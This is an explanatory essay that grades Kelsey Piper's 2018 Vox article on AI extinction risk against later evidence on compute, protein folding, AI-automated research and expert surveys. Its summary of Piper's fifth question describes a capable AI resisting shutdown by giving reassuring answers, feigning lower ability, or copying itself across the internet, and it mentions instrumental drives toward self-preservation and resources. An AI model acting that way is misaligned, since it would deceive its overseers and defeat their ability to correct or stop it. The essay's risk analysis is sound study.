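# Kelsey Piper's 2018 Vox article on the threat from AI, judged against events

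## What the article said and how to check it

"The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity" is an explanatory article by the American journalist Kelsey Piper, which the news site Vox published on 21 December 2018. Piper explains to general readers why some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, why others doubt it, and how little anyone was then doing about it. In November 2020 the EA Handbook, an introductory reader on effective altruism, included the article in its chapter on AI.

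Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, from evidence, how to do the most good with their money and time. Piper founded a student group for it at Stanford, where she took a degree in symbolic systems, and ran the writing team at the recruitment company Triplebyte before she joined Vox in 2018. She is now a staff writer at the magazine The Argument, where AI is one of her subjects. Her article appeared in Future Perfect, a Vox section that was then two months old. According to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), the Rockefeller Foundation paid $380,000 over 14 months to launch the section, with Dylan Matthews, Abby Higgins and Piper as its writers. A year later, in a talk to effective altruists titled *Future Perfect*, Piper described the section as journalism through an effective-altruist lens, but editorially independent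 of the movement. She said Vox wanted every article to be "accessible to a smart reader with no prior background", which may be one reason the AI article has so few numbers.

In December 2018 the best AI systems were each built for a narrow range of tasks. Programs beat the strongest human players at chess and Go, translated between languages, and made convincing photographs of people who did not exist. Most of the recent advances came from deep learning, in which engineers train a many-layered neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, on data instead of writing the rules by hand. The public did not yet know about large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT came out almost four years later. Nobody could yet buy a general-purpose agent, an AI system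 that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to complete a task. Piper wrote that nobody knew how to design a system that "reads a book and retains an understanding of the concepts".

### The nine questions

1. *What is AI?* Piper separates narrow AI, which beats people in one defined field, from general AI, which would do so in many and did not yet exist. Narrow AI was becoming less narrow, she writes, because the same learning methods now worked for vision, language and games. The harm so far came from the gap between what people tell a system to do and what they want it to do.
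2. *Could a computer ever match a person's intelligence?* Piper thinks so, but says that the systems of 2018 were nowhere near it. For most of the field's history researchers had too little compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system, and compute was getting cheaper. A system that was good at nothing but AI engineering might also start recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn.
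3. *How exactly could it wipe us out?* By pursuing a goal that its makers did not quite intend. Piper's evidence is specification gaming, where a system meets the stated measure of success but misses what people wanted (researchers call it reward hacking when it occurs in training). She then follows the computer scientist Steve Omohundro to instrumental goals, aims such as getting resources or staying switched on, which help with almost any final goal. In her most extreme scenario a system with the job of estimating a number kills everyone to free up the world's computers for the calculation.
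4. *When did scientists first start worrying about AI risk?* Almost as soon as there were computers. Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, and his colleague I. J. Good came to expect extinction. In this century Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up the worry; Piper also quotes sceptics, and thinks the two camps are closer than they sound.
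5. *Why not simply switch off a machine that became too powerful?* Because a capable system could foresee the attempt and give reassuring answers, pretend to be dumber than it was, or send copies of itself over the internet. And since many companies and governments will build such systems, everyone's safety depends on the least cautious of them.
6. *What are we doing right now to avoid an AI apocalypse?* Very little. Piper cites an estimate of around 50 people in the world working full time on technical AI safety, and finds hardly any policy planning or international collaboration.
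7. *Is this really likelier to kill us all than, say, climate change?* Most experts in the AI field think so, Piper reports, because climate change, however catastrophic, is unlikely to kill everyone. She adds that predictions about the climate are much more confident than predictions about AI.
8. *Is there a possibility that AI can be benevolent?* Yes, if people solve the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Piper warns that a clever system could understand human values perfectly well without sharing them.
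9. *I just really want to know: how worried should we be?* Piper names no level of worry. She compares advanced AI to a rocket, which engineers have to get right before launch, and concludes that "we should definitely be doing our homework".

Piper discloses under the sixth question that she donated to MIRI in 2017 and 2018. She also describes MIRI's work and cites its founder as an authority, though a donor can still describe a cause accurately. Several of her other sources also came from institutes set up to study the danger. For example, CHAI (2018), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, noted on the day of publication that she had quoted Stuart Russell and Rosie Campbell. Anyone checking the article therefore has to find out which people Piper means by "experts" or "researchers".

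### Five steps

A checker first needs to establish what the article said when it was published. Publishers can change a web page without changing its address, so a sentence that looks prescient today may have been edited later. The blog TheWAY copied the whole article on 27 December 2018, six days after it came out. A checker can compare that copy with Vox's page, look for an update notice, and mark each sentence that differs. The copy is useful only for reading and comparison, so a checker should cite Piper's article in Vox and judge it by its December 2018 wording.

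Piper often moves from other people's views to her own within a few lines, so a checker has to work out whose claim is whose. She writes in her own voice that goal-driven systems will "work to preserve themselves, accumulate more resources, and become more efficient", and two sentences later that "scientists like Omohundro predict more adversarial behavior". Piper is responsible for whether the first claim is true. For the second, a checker has to find out both whether Omohundro predicted that and whether the prediction was right, and the answers may differ.

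The third step is to separate descriptions of 2018 from predictions. Her remark about reading a book describes 2018, so a system that digests books in 2026 does not make it false. Her remarks about self-preservation are a prediction, at least for systems more capable than those of 2018, and only later events can settle it.

Next, before looking at the outcome, the checker writes down what would count for the claim and what would count against it. For example, Piper thinks connecting AI systems to the internet is probably a terrible idea, but expects people to keep doing it. Evidence for her expectation would be leading developers routinely connecting their most capable systems, and evidence against it would be developers routinely keeping those systems offline. Nobody in 2026 can do this step without already knowing something about the outcome, so the best substitute is a standard that someone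 wrote down at the time, before the result was known.

Finally, each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim is *borne out* if events match its wording in substance. It is *partly borne out* if the core was right but the size, mechanism or scope was wrong. It is *not borne out* if events went the other way, or if a description was wrong when Piper wrote it. It is *not yet testable* if the conditions it depends on have not arisen, as with most claims about systems far more capable than people.

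None of this yields a forecasting score. Forecasters commonly grade a probability with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability they gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64, which is worse. The formula can't be applied to Piper's article because she gives no probability of extinction to use as *p* and no date for general AI by which to determine *o*. Humanity's survival to December 2026 is also almost no evidence of whether she was right, because she never wrote that the danger would arrive by then.

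Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, took a bigger risk of being wrong than Piper did when he wrote a year-by-year story in August 2021 about the world up to 2026. Because he had done so, Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, could go through the story with him and count hits, such as the arrival of AI assistants, and misses, such as a flood of AI propaganda and an easing of the chip shortage in 2024. Kokotajlo still conceded that his predictions about chip factories were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge", and this problem affects far more of Piper's article than of his story.

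### How grading goes wrong

Hindsight is hard to avoid because it changes what a sentence seems to mean. Piper's remark that narrow AI "is getting less narrow" now reads like a forecast of chatbots that write code, poems and legal letters. In 2018 she supported it by pointing out that researchers could tackle computer vision, language processing and platform games with the same approaches. She was claiming that these tasks could share a training method, not that a single system would soon do them all. The remark should be judged on what she wrote.

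Piper's vague predictions also deserve no credit. She writes near the end that AI looks like a technology that "will change the world when it arrives", and it is hard to imagine a future that would have proved her wrong. Nor does she deserve credit for claims that nobody disputed. She expected startups, large technology companies and governments all to work on advanced AI, and in 2018 all of them already did. People did dispute the danger, even at Vox. Before Future Perfect existed, Matthews, its lead writer, had published a piece at Vox worrying that speculation about AI was distracting effective altruists from the world's poorest people and from animals. Matthews now says in *The AI people have been right a lot* that this was plainly a mistake.

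The choice of which claims to grade can also affect the score. In *Everything I've Said About AI Since 2016*, a review of a decade of his own predictions, Miessler admits that grading his own work and choosing which predictions to include both push the score up, however honest he tries to be. The labels can inflate it too. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* reports that the first published version of that review had ten grades, and readers noticed that seven of them were "flavors of being right". The revised version has five, including one for statements that nobody could grade, which are left out of the count. Two of the four verdicts used here are favourable, so "partly borne out" should go only to a claim with identifiable parts that were right and wrong.

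### A worked example: protein folding

In her last answer, Piper writes that at a conference in early December Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had "cracked open a longstanding problem in biology: predicting how proteins fold". A protein is a chain of amino acids that twists into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. According to Fortune (2020), the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in his 1972 Nobel speech that the DNA sequence alone should determine that shape. If so, a computer should be able to predict the shape from the sequence without laboratory experiments.

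Researchers test their attempts in CASP, a contest that takes place every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and send in their predictions. The usual measure, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

*P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom) of their positions measured in the laboratory, and the other terms are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. DeepMind's entry, AlphaFold, relied on neural networks. Senior, Evans and colleagues explain in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* that one of these networks predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, which then guided the search for a shape that fitted them.

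The sentence is Piper's own assertion about something that had already happened. The test depends on what "cracked open" means. If it means "solved", AlphaFold's predictions should have been about as accurate as laboratory results. If it means that DeepMind had made the first major breakthrough, the improvement should be much larger than usual, and the approach should lead to further progress. An ordinary gain, or an approach that led no further, would count against her on either reading.

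AlphaFold won the contest. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind builds an AI that can predict how proteins fold* (2018) reported that it beat 97 other entries. AlQuraishi, who had competed in the same contest, put it comfortably ahead of the runner-up on proteins with novel folds in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. But on the day Piper's article came out, the blogger automatic-ally asked in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018) whether DeepMind had really broken the problem open "as Kelsey says". The best score had risen from 40 to about 58, which was about 1.8 times the average gain between contests and left about two more gains of that size before 100. The following July, KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) estimated that even at AlphaFold's new pace, programs would need about four more years to get a protein's overall shape reliably right. DeepMind's own Senior, Jumper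 and Hassabis were more modest than Piper, calling the system the company's "first significant milestone" in using AI for scientific discovery in *AlphaFold*.

Those were fair yardsticks, written before anyone knew the outcome, and DeepMind beat them easily. According to the announcement reproduced in IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the proteins at the next contest, in November 2020, a level at which the remaining differences are about as large as the expected experimental errors. That result is not strictly comparable with the earlier 58, which is a typical score, apparently for the hardest proteins, while the two-thirds is a share of all of them. Still, if two-thirds of the scores are above 90, the median is too, and the difference in categories can't explain a gap that large. A specialist writing for the protein-research blog Blopig called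 the magnitude of the breakthrough "undeniable", and AlQuraishi gave *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* the subtitle "It feels like one's child has left home." The contest proteins were single ones, though, and predicting how several fit together remained to be done.

In July 2022 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted structures for nearly every known protein, and in 2024 two of the system's makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2 as to cite typical structural biology research, and that a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, now designs drugs with the technology. The company is describing its own product, and citations don't measure benefit to patients, but they do show that other scientists found AlphaFold useful.

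The verdict on Piper's sentence is "partly borne out". By December 2018 DeepMind had made real progress on protein folding, about twice the usual advance, and within two years it had solved most of the problem. But a score of 58 was far from a solution, and many of her readers will have taken "cracked open" to mean one. AlphaFold 2, which scored above 90 in 2020, was a substantially redesigned system, and crediting the 2018 sentence with its result would be the kind of hindsight the procedure is meant to prevent.

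## Checking the claims about AI progress

### "Narrow AI is getting less narrow"

Piper's remark was about shared training methods. She was right if those methods later extended to tasks beyond vision, language and games, and wrong if engineers had to return to building each kind of system differently.

The methods did spread, but through next-word prediction, which Piper did not mention. Her answer covers language only as speech recognition, transcription and translation. In June 2018, six months before her article, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI had described the first GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a neural network to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. This training doesn't require anyone to label the text, and predicting the next word well often takes some knowledge of the subject. A network that reliably completes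 "The capital of Peru is" has learned a fact, and one that can continue a half-written computer program has learned some of the program's logic.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, two months after the article. It had learned from eight million web pages, and it could summarise and translate a little although nobody had trained it to do either. GPT-3, which followed in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Developers then cut images and sound into pieces that a network could handle much as it handles words. They also added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. That stage now accounts for a good deal of the progress. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but Radar Digital's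 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability as 130, 133 and 140.

Exam results show how far this went. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects, on which guessing would score 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI lists scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so that left little more to measure. Phan and colleagues published a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, in January 2025, when the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2. The starting score was low partly because the exam's makers threw out questions that models could already answer, and Fable 5.2 could use tools.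 Even so, a jump of that size in under two years is hard to attribute to the test conditions.

In 2026 the same kind of model also began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, can all hold at once. Computer scientists widely assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input, and OpenAI published its own computer-checked proof that the assumption was false. A month earlier, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, though a mathematician working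 on the same problem disputes the credit.

Specialised systems such as AlphaFold still exist, but they too use neural networks that learn from data. The verdict is "borne out". Piper gets credit for spotting the trend, though she did not foresee the language models that carried it furthest.

### Books, desks and cars

The limits Piper listed under her second question only had to be true in 2018. How quickly each one went out of date gives some indication of which kinds of ability deep learning reached first.

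Piper was right that AI in 2018 could not read a book and retain its concepts. The first GPT had been trained on thousands of books but could not have discussed one sensibly. By 2024 this had changed. Google's Gemini Team reported in *Gemini 1.5* that its model, given a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, learned to translate into it about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated example sentences and very little from the explanations of grammar. That is a fair objection to the Kalamang result, but it is much harder to raise against models that prove new theorems, which have to combine concepts from a large literature. Retention is still limited, though, because a model that reads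 a book in a conversation normally keeps it only as long as the text, or notes on it, remains available.

Piper wrote that it was hard to design a system that could enter a building for the first time, climb the stairs and find a particular person's desk. This is a better test of general ability than it sounds, because a robot has to recognise what it sees, keep track of where it has been, work out where a desk is likely to be, and stay upright. Robots have since managed large parts of this. In *NaVILA*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave legged robots directions in ordinary language through workplaces, homes and outdoor areas, and the robots succeeded in 88% of the real-world trials. But those robots were given a route, and Piper's would have to find its own. The company Physical Intelligence showed in *π0.5* (2025) that a wheeled robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never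 been in. Neither is quite the task Piper described, but each would have been remarkable in 2018. Piper claimed only that the task was hard, and that was accurate.

In the wording TheWAY preserved, Piper's article says that self-driving cars "are still mediocre under the best conditions". She presents this as a point made by the field's pessimists. She does not dispute it, and she had little reason to. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its first paid taxi service the month the article appeared, but the service ran in the dry, spacious suburbs of Phoenix with human safety drivers at the wheel.

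Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week without a driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, in which its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company chose the comparison, but over so many miles chance can't explain the gap. On 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways, because several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. So the cars are far better than mediocre in ordinary traffic, but in odd situations they still make mistakes that a learner driver would probably avoid. The pessimists were right about the state of the technology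 in 2018, but that turned out to be a poor reason to expect little from AI, a conclusion Piper had already declined to draw.

She also quoted a saying in the field, "everything that's easy is hard, and everything that's hard is easy", which describes the order of events fairly well. Machines were proving new theorems before they could reliably go upstairs in an unfamiliar building and find a particular desk.

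### Computing power as the brake

Piper claimed that a shortage of compute had "in large part" held AI back, and that the cost of compute was falling by a factor of 10 every 10 years. Both the price and the explanation that rests on it need checking.

The price is easy. A tenfold fall in ten years is about 1.26-fold a year, and over the eight years to December 2026 a fixed budget would come to buy

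10^(8/10) = 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3

times as much computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the measured improvement at about 1.3-fold a year, which would make it 8.2 times. Piper's figure was slightly low and perfectly serviceable.

But 6.3 times the computing is not enough to get from GPT-2 to the models of 2026. Sevilla and Roldán of the research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train the leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that growth, and most of the rest came from developers buying many more chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives the company's spending on compute and infrastructure as $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 90 times the 2023 rate. Over those three years, Piper's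 price trend would only have about doubled the computing each dollar bought. She explained why a given computer would get cheaper, but didn't mention that companies might soon be willing to pay for a hundred times as many.

Her explanation also left out better algorithms. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it took in later years to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less. Chip improvements at the classic rate, known as Moore's law, would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same period. Most of the algorithmic gain had already happened when Piper was writing, although nobody had yet measured it in this way.

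For language models the estimates are higher and much shakier. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each model, and then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is the score, *F* the amount of compute used in training, *k* the benefit of adding compute, and *b* the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes built to the same recipe. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is *k*, which rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, and depending on the family the answer runs from no improvement at all to a factor of 50. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses an older estimate of about 3. Even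 that more cautious rate, if it held for eight years, would multiply to more than 6,000, against 6.3 from cheaper hardware.

Part of what is called algorithmic progress is better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year, which is far below Ho and colleagues' estimate.

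One likely reason for the gap is that Patel and Han's models were tiny. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations bring substantial gains only in large training runs. This partly supports Piper's claim that many algorithms "turned out to work quite well" once researchers could run them with more computing power. If some algorithms need scale to work at all, nobody can neatly divide the credit for progress between algorithms and computing power.

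The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published figures on how its models had improved since 2023. Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, from early 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵. If training compute had kept to the old trend of fourfold growth a year, it would have passed 10²⁷ operations by late 2026, so some of the best models in the world are well below that trend. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning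 all use it.

The verdict is "partly borne out". Piper was right about the price of computing, and more computing did make AI much more capable. But falling prices were the smallest of the three causes, and a reader who relied on her account would have expected much slower progress than occurred.

### Matching the brain

Piper wrote that "by most estimates" AI was approaching the era when it "can have the computing resources that we humans enjoy". All such estimates are indirect, because brains don't do arithmetic in a form that engineers can measure directly.

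The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power starts from its anatomy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Other researchers take a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do, such as the retina, and scale up the program's computing needs to the whole brain. A third method is to calculate how much computation physics allows on the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than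 10²¹ at less than 10%.

The range depends heavily on how much biological detail matters. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain's signalling cells would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that simulating individual molecules would take 10⁴³. Few people think intelligence depends on molecular detail, but no experiment has settled how much detail is needed.

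Computer hardware has reached Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nvidia's V100, the best AI chip of 2018, peaked at roughly 10¹⁴, and the company's H100 of 2022 reached about 10¹⁵. Developers now link such chips by the hundred thousand, for a combined peak of about 10²⁰. Training a model can also now take more computation than a brain would perform by age thirty. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second the brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations. GPT-3's training took about a third of that, and GPT-4's took about twenty times the brain's total, on Epoch AI's estimate.

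As worded, Piper's claim about what most estimates implied is borne out, but it turned out to be less informative than it looks. GPT-4 was trained with many times the computation a person's brain does in a lifetime and still made elementary mistakes, so reaching the brain's level of computing power did not by itself give AI the brain's abilities.

### AI that builds AI

Piper imagined recursive self-improvement starting with an AI that was "inferior to humans at everything, with one exception": AI engineering. She said machine-learning engineers joked about how much of their own work could be automated.

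The engineers were right. In October 2026, Infobae reported, citing a securities filing, that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The company also tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times.

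AI research also requires deciding what to try, which is harder than writing code. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's figure for August, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic also asked Claude for a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. A second Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the first Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

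OpenAI's experience is similar. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour in its research organisation. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

How much faster all this makes AI progress is much less clear. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists reasons, such as wordier code and programs that nobody would have bothered to write before. A deeper reason is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

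progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

By this formula, if compute stays the same, AI that makes researchers 3.5 times as productive only doubles the pace of progress, which agrees with METR's own guess. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic also bought more compute to keep its faster researchers supplied, and that AI caused less than half of the speed-up once this is taken into account.

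Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, and people still wrote nearly all of the company's code. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning therefore explain the start of the acceleration better than AI-written code does, though AI may have added to it since.

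Piper also imagined an AI that was good only at AI engineering. The models that actually write AI code are the same ones that pass the exams and prove the theorems described above, and nobody had to build a specialized system. Her example was a thought experiment, not a failed forecast, but it may have led readers to watch for the wrong kind of machine.

Events have borne out Piper's claim that AI could take over much of the work of building AI. Her runaway scenario can't be tested yet, because people still choose the goals. Anthropic wrote of full self-improvement in mid-2026, "We are not there yet." *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what the companies choose to publish.

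## Checking the claims about expert opinion and preparation

### "Most experts in the AI field"

Piper claims that "most experts in the AI field" see a much larger extinction risk in AI than in climate change. In the text that TheWAY copied, this claim rests on the views of existential risk analysts, who study threats to humanity's survival. They are not the same people as AI researchers, and their views on climate change don't show what AI researchers think about AI.

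To support the claim, Piper needed a survey that asked AI researchers about the dangers of both AI and climate change. She names none, and the two best-known polls of the time did not ask about climate change or ask respondents to compare dangers.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the larger survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. One question was about the long-run effect on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave probabilities for five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median probability was 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad".

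Piper may have combined two findings. A researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction, and accepts that climate change almost certainly won't, thinks AI is the larger extinction risk. That is a reasonable guess about what many AI researchers would have said, but nobody had asked them about climate change, and some of the 5% was probably for disasters short of extinction.

The other poll seemed to point the opposite way. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, used it for an article headlined "No, experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity", which Piper cites. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the poll asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) a single question, when "we" would achieve superintelligence, and 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years,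 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that the fellows saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the poll had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. They added that the same logic would let people ignore climate change. They were right, so Etzioni's poll is not evidence against Piper's claim.

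Later surveys give a better picture of what AI researchers think about extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023 and report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The table shows the probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome and the year by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence.

| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% | Even chance by |
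|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 5% | – | – | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 14% | 48% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2047 |

The expected date moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The median risk estimate stayed the same, and the mean fell. A separate survey from 2019, the nearest in time to Piper's article, found a median of only 2% among 524 researchers.

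None of these surveys made the comparison with climate change. The closest one that Grace and colleagues mention is a 2022 survey of 327 language-processing researchers. It asked whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed.

Of the four verdicts, "not yet testable" fits best, because checking the claim would require a survey that asked the same researchers about both risks. Regardless of later events, Piper made a mistake by presenting an inference as a finding about what most experts believed, and a reader in 2018 had no way to tell the difference.

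### How much the wording matters

In 2023 each researcher also answered one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The first asked for the chance that AI would cause such an outcome in any way, and the median was 5%. The second asked only about cases in which people lose control of advanced AI. Every such case also counts under the first question, so

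P(extinction or disempowerment through loss of control) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment through AI)

and the second answer should have been the same or lower. The median was 10%. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but describing a particular way for things to go wrong apparently made disaster seem more likely.

The dates are just as sensitive to wording. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better than people by 2047, and every *occupation* better by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Wording can also change the general public's estimates of extinction risk from AI almost a millionfold. People gave far lower numbers when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

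Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to be written from the point of view of people who already expected doom. If many sceptics did the same, the results would exaggerate the field's concern.

The survey's organisers answer this fairly well in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025. They say the invitation didn't mention risk, they paid participants, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. They also looked separately at researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. That group's median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so researchers who were already worried can't have produced the figure by themselves. The organisers are defending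 their own work, but this last check is hard to dispute.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows what happens without such precautions. It put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. The slightly different wording and the improvement in AI between the two surveys may account for some of the gap, but people who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

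The newest large survey asked a very different question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with a median of 5%, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction in the long run and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But it does count against any suggestion that extinction is the field's main concern. The response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which was writing before its own 2024 results were out.

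The researchers are also not especially good at forecasting AI. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, which would put the solution in 2043 or later. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but they don't reliably indicate how likely extinction is.

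### "A growing common ground"

Piper wrote that there was no expert consensus about the danger, "far from it", but that experts increasingly agreed the possibilities were worth thinking about, investing in and researching. She cited Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who thought an AI uprising was very unlikely but still wanted people to design precautions.

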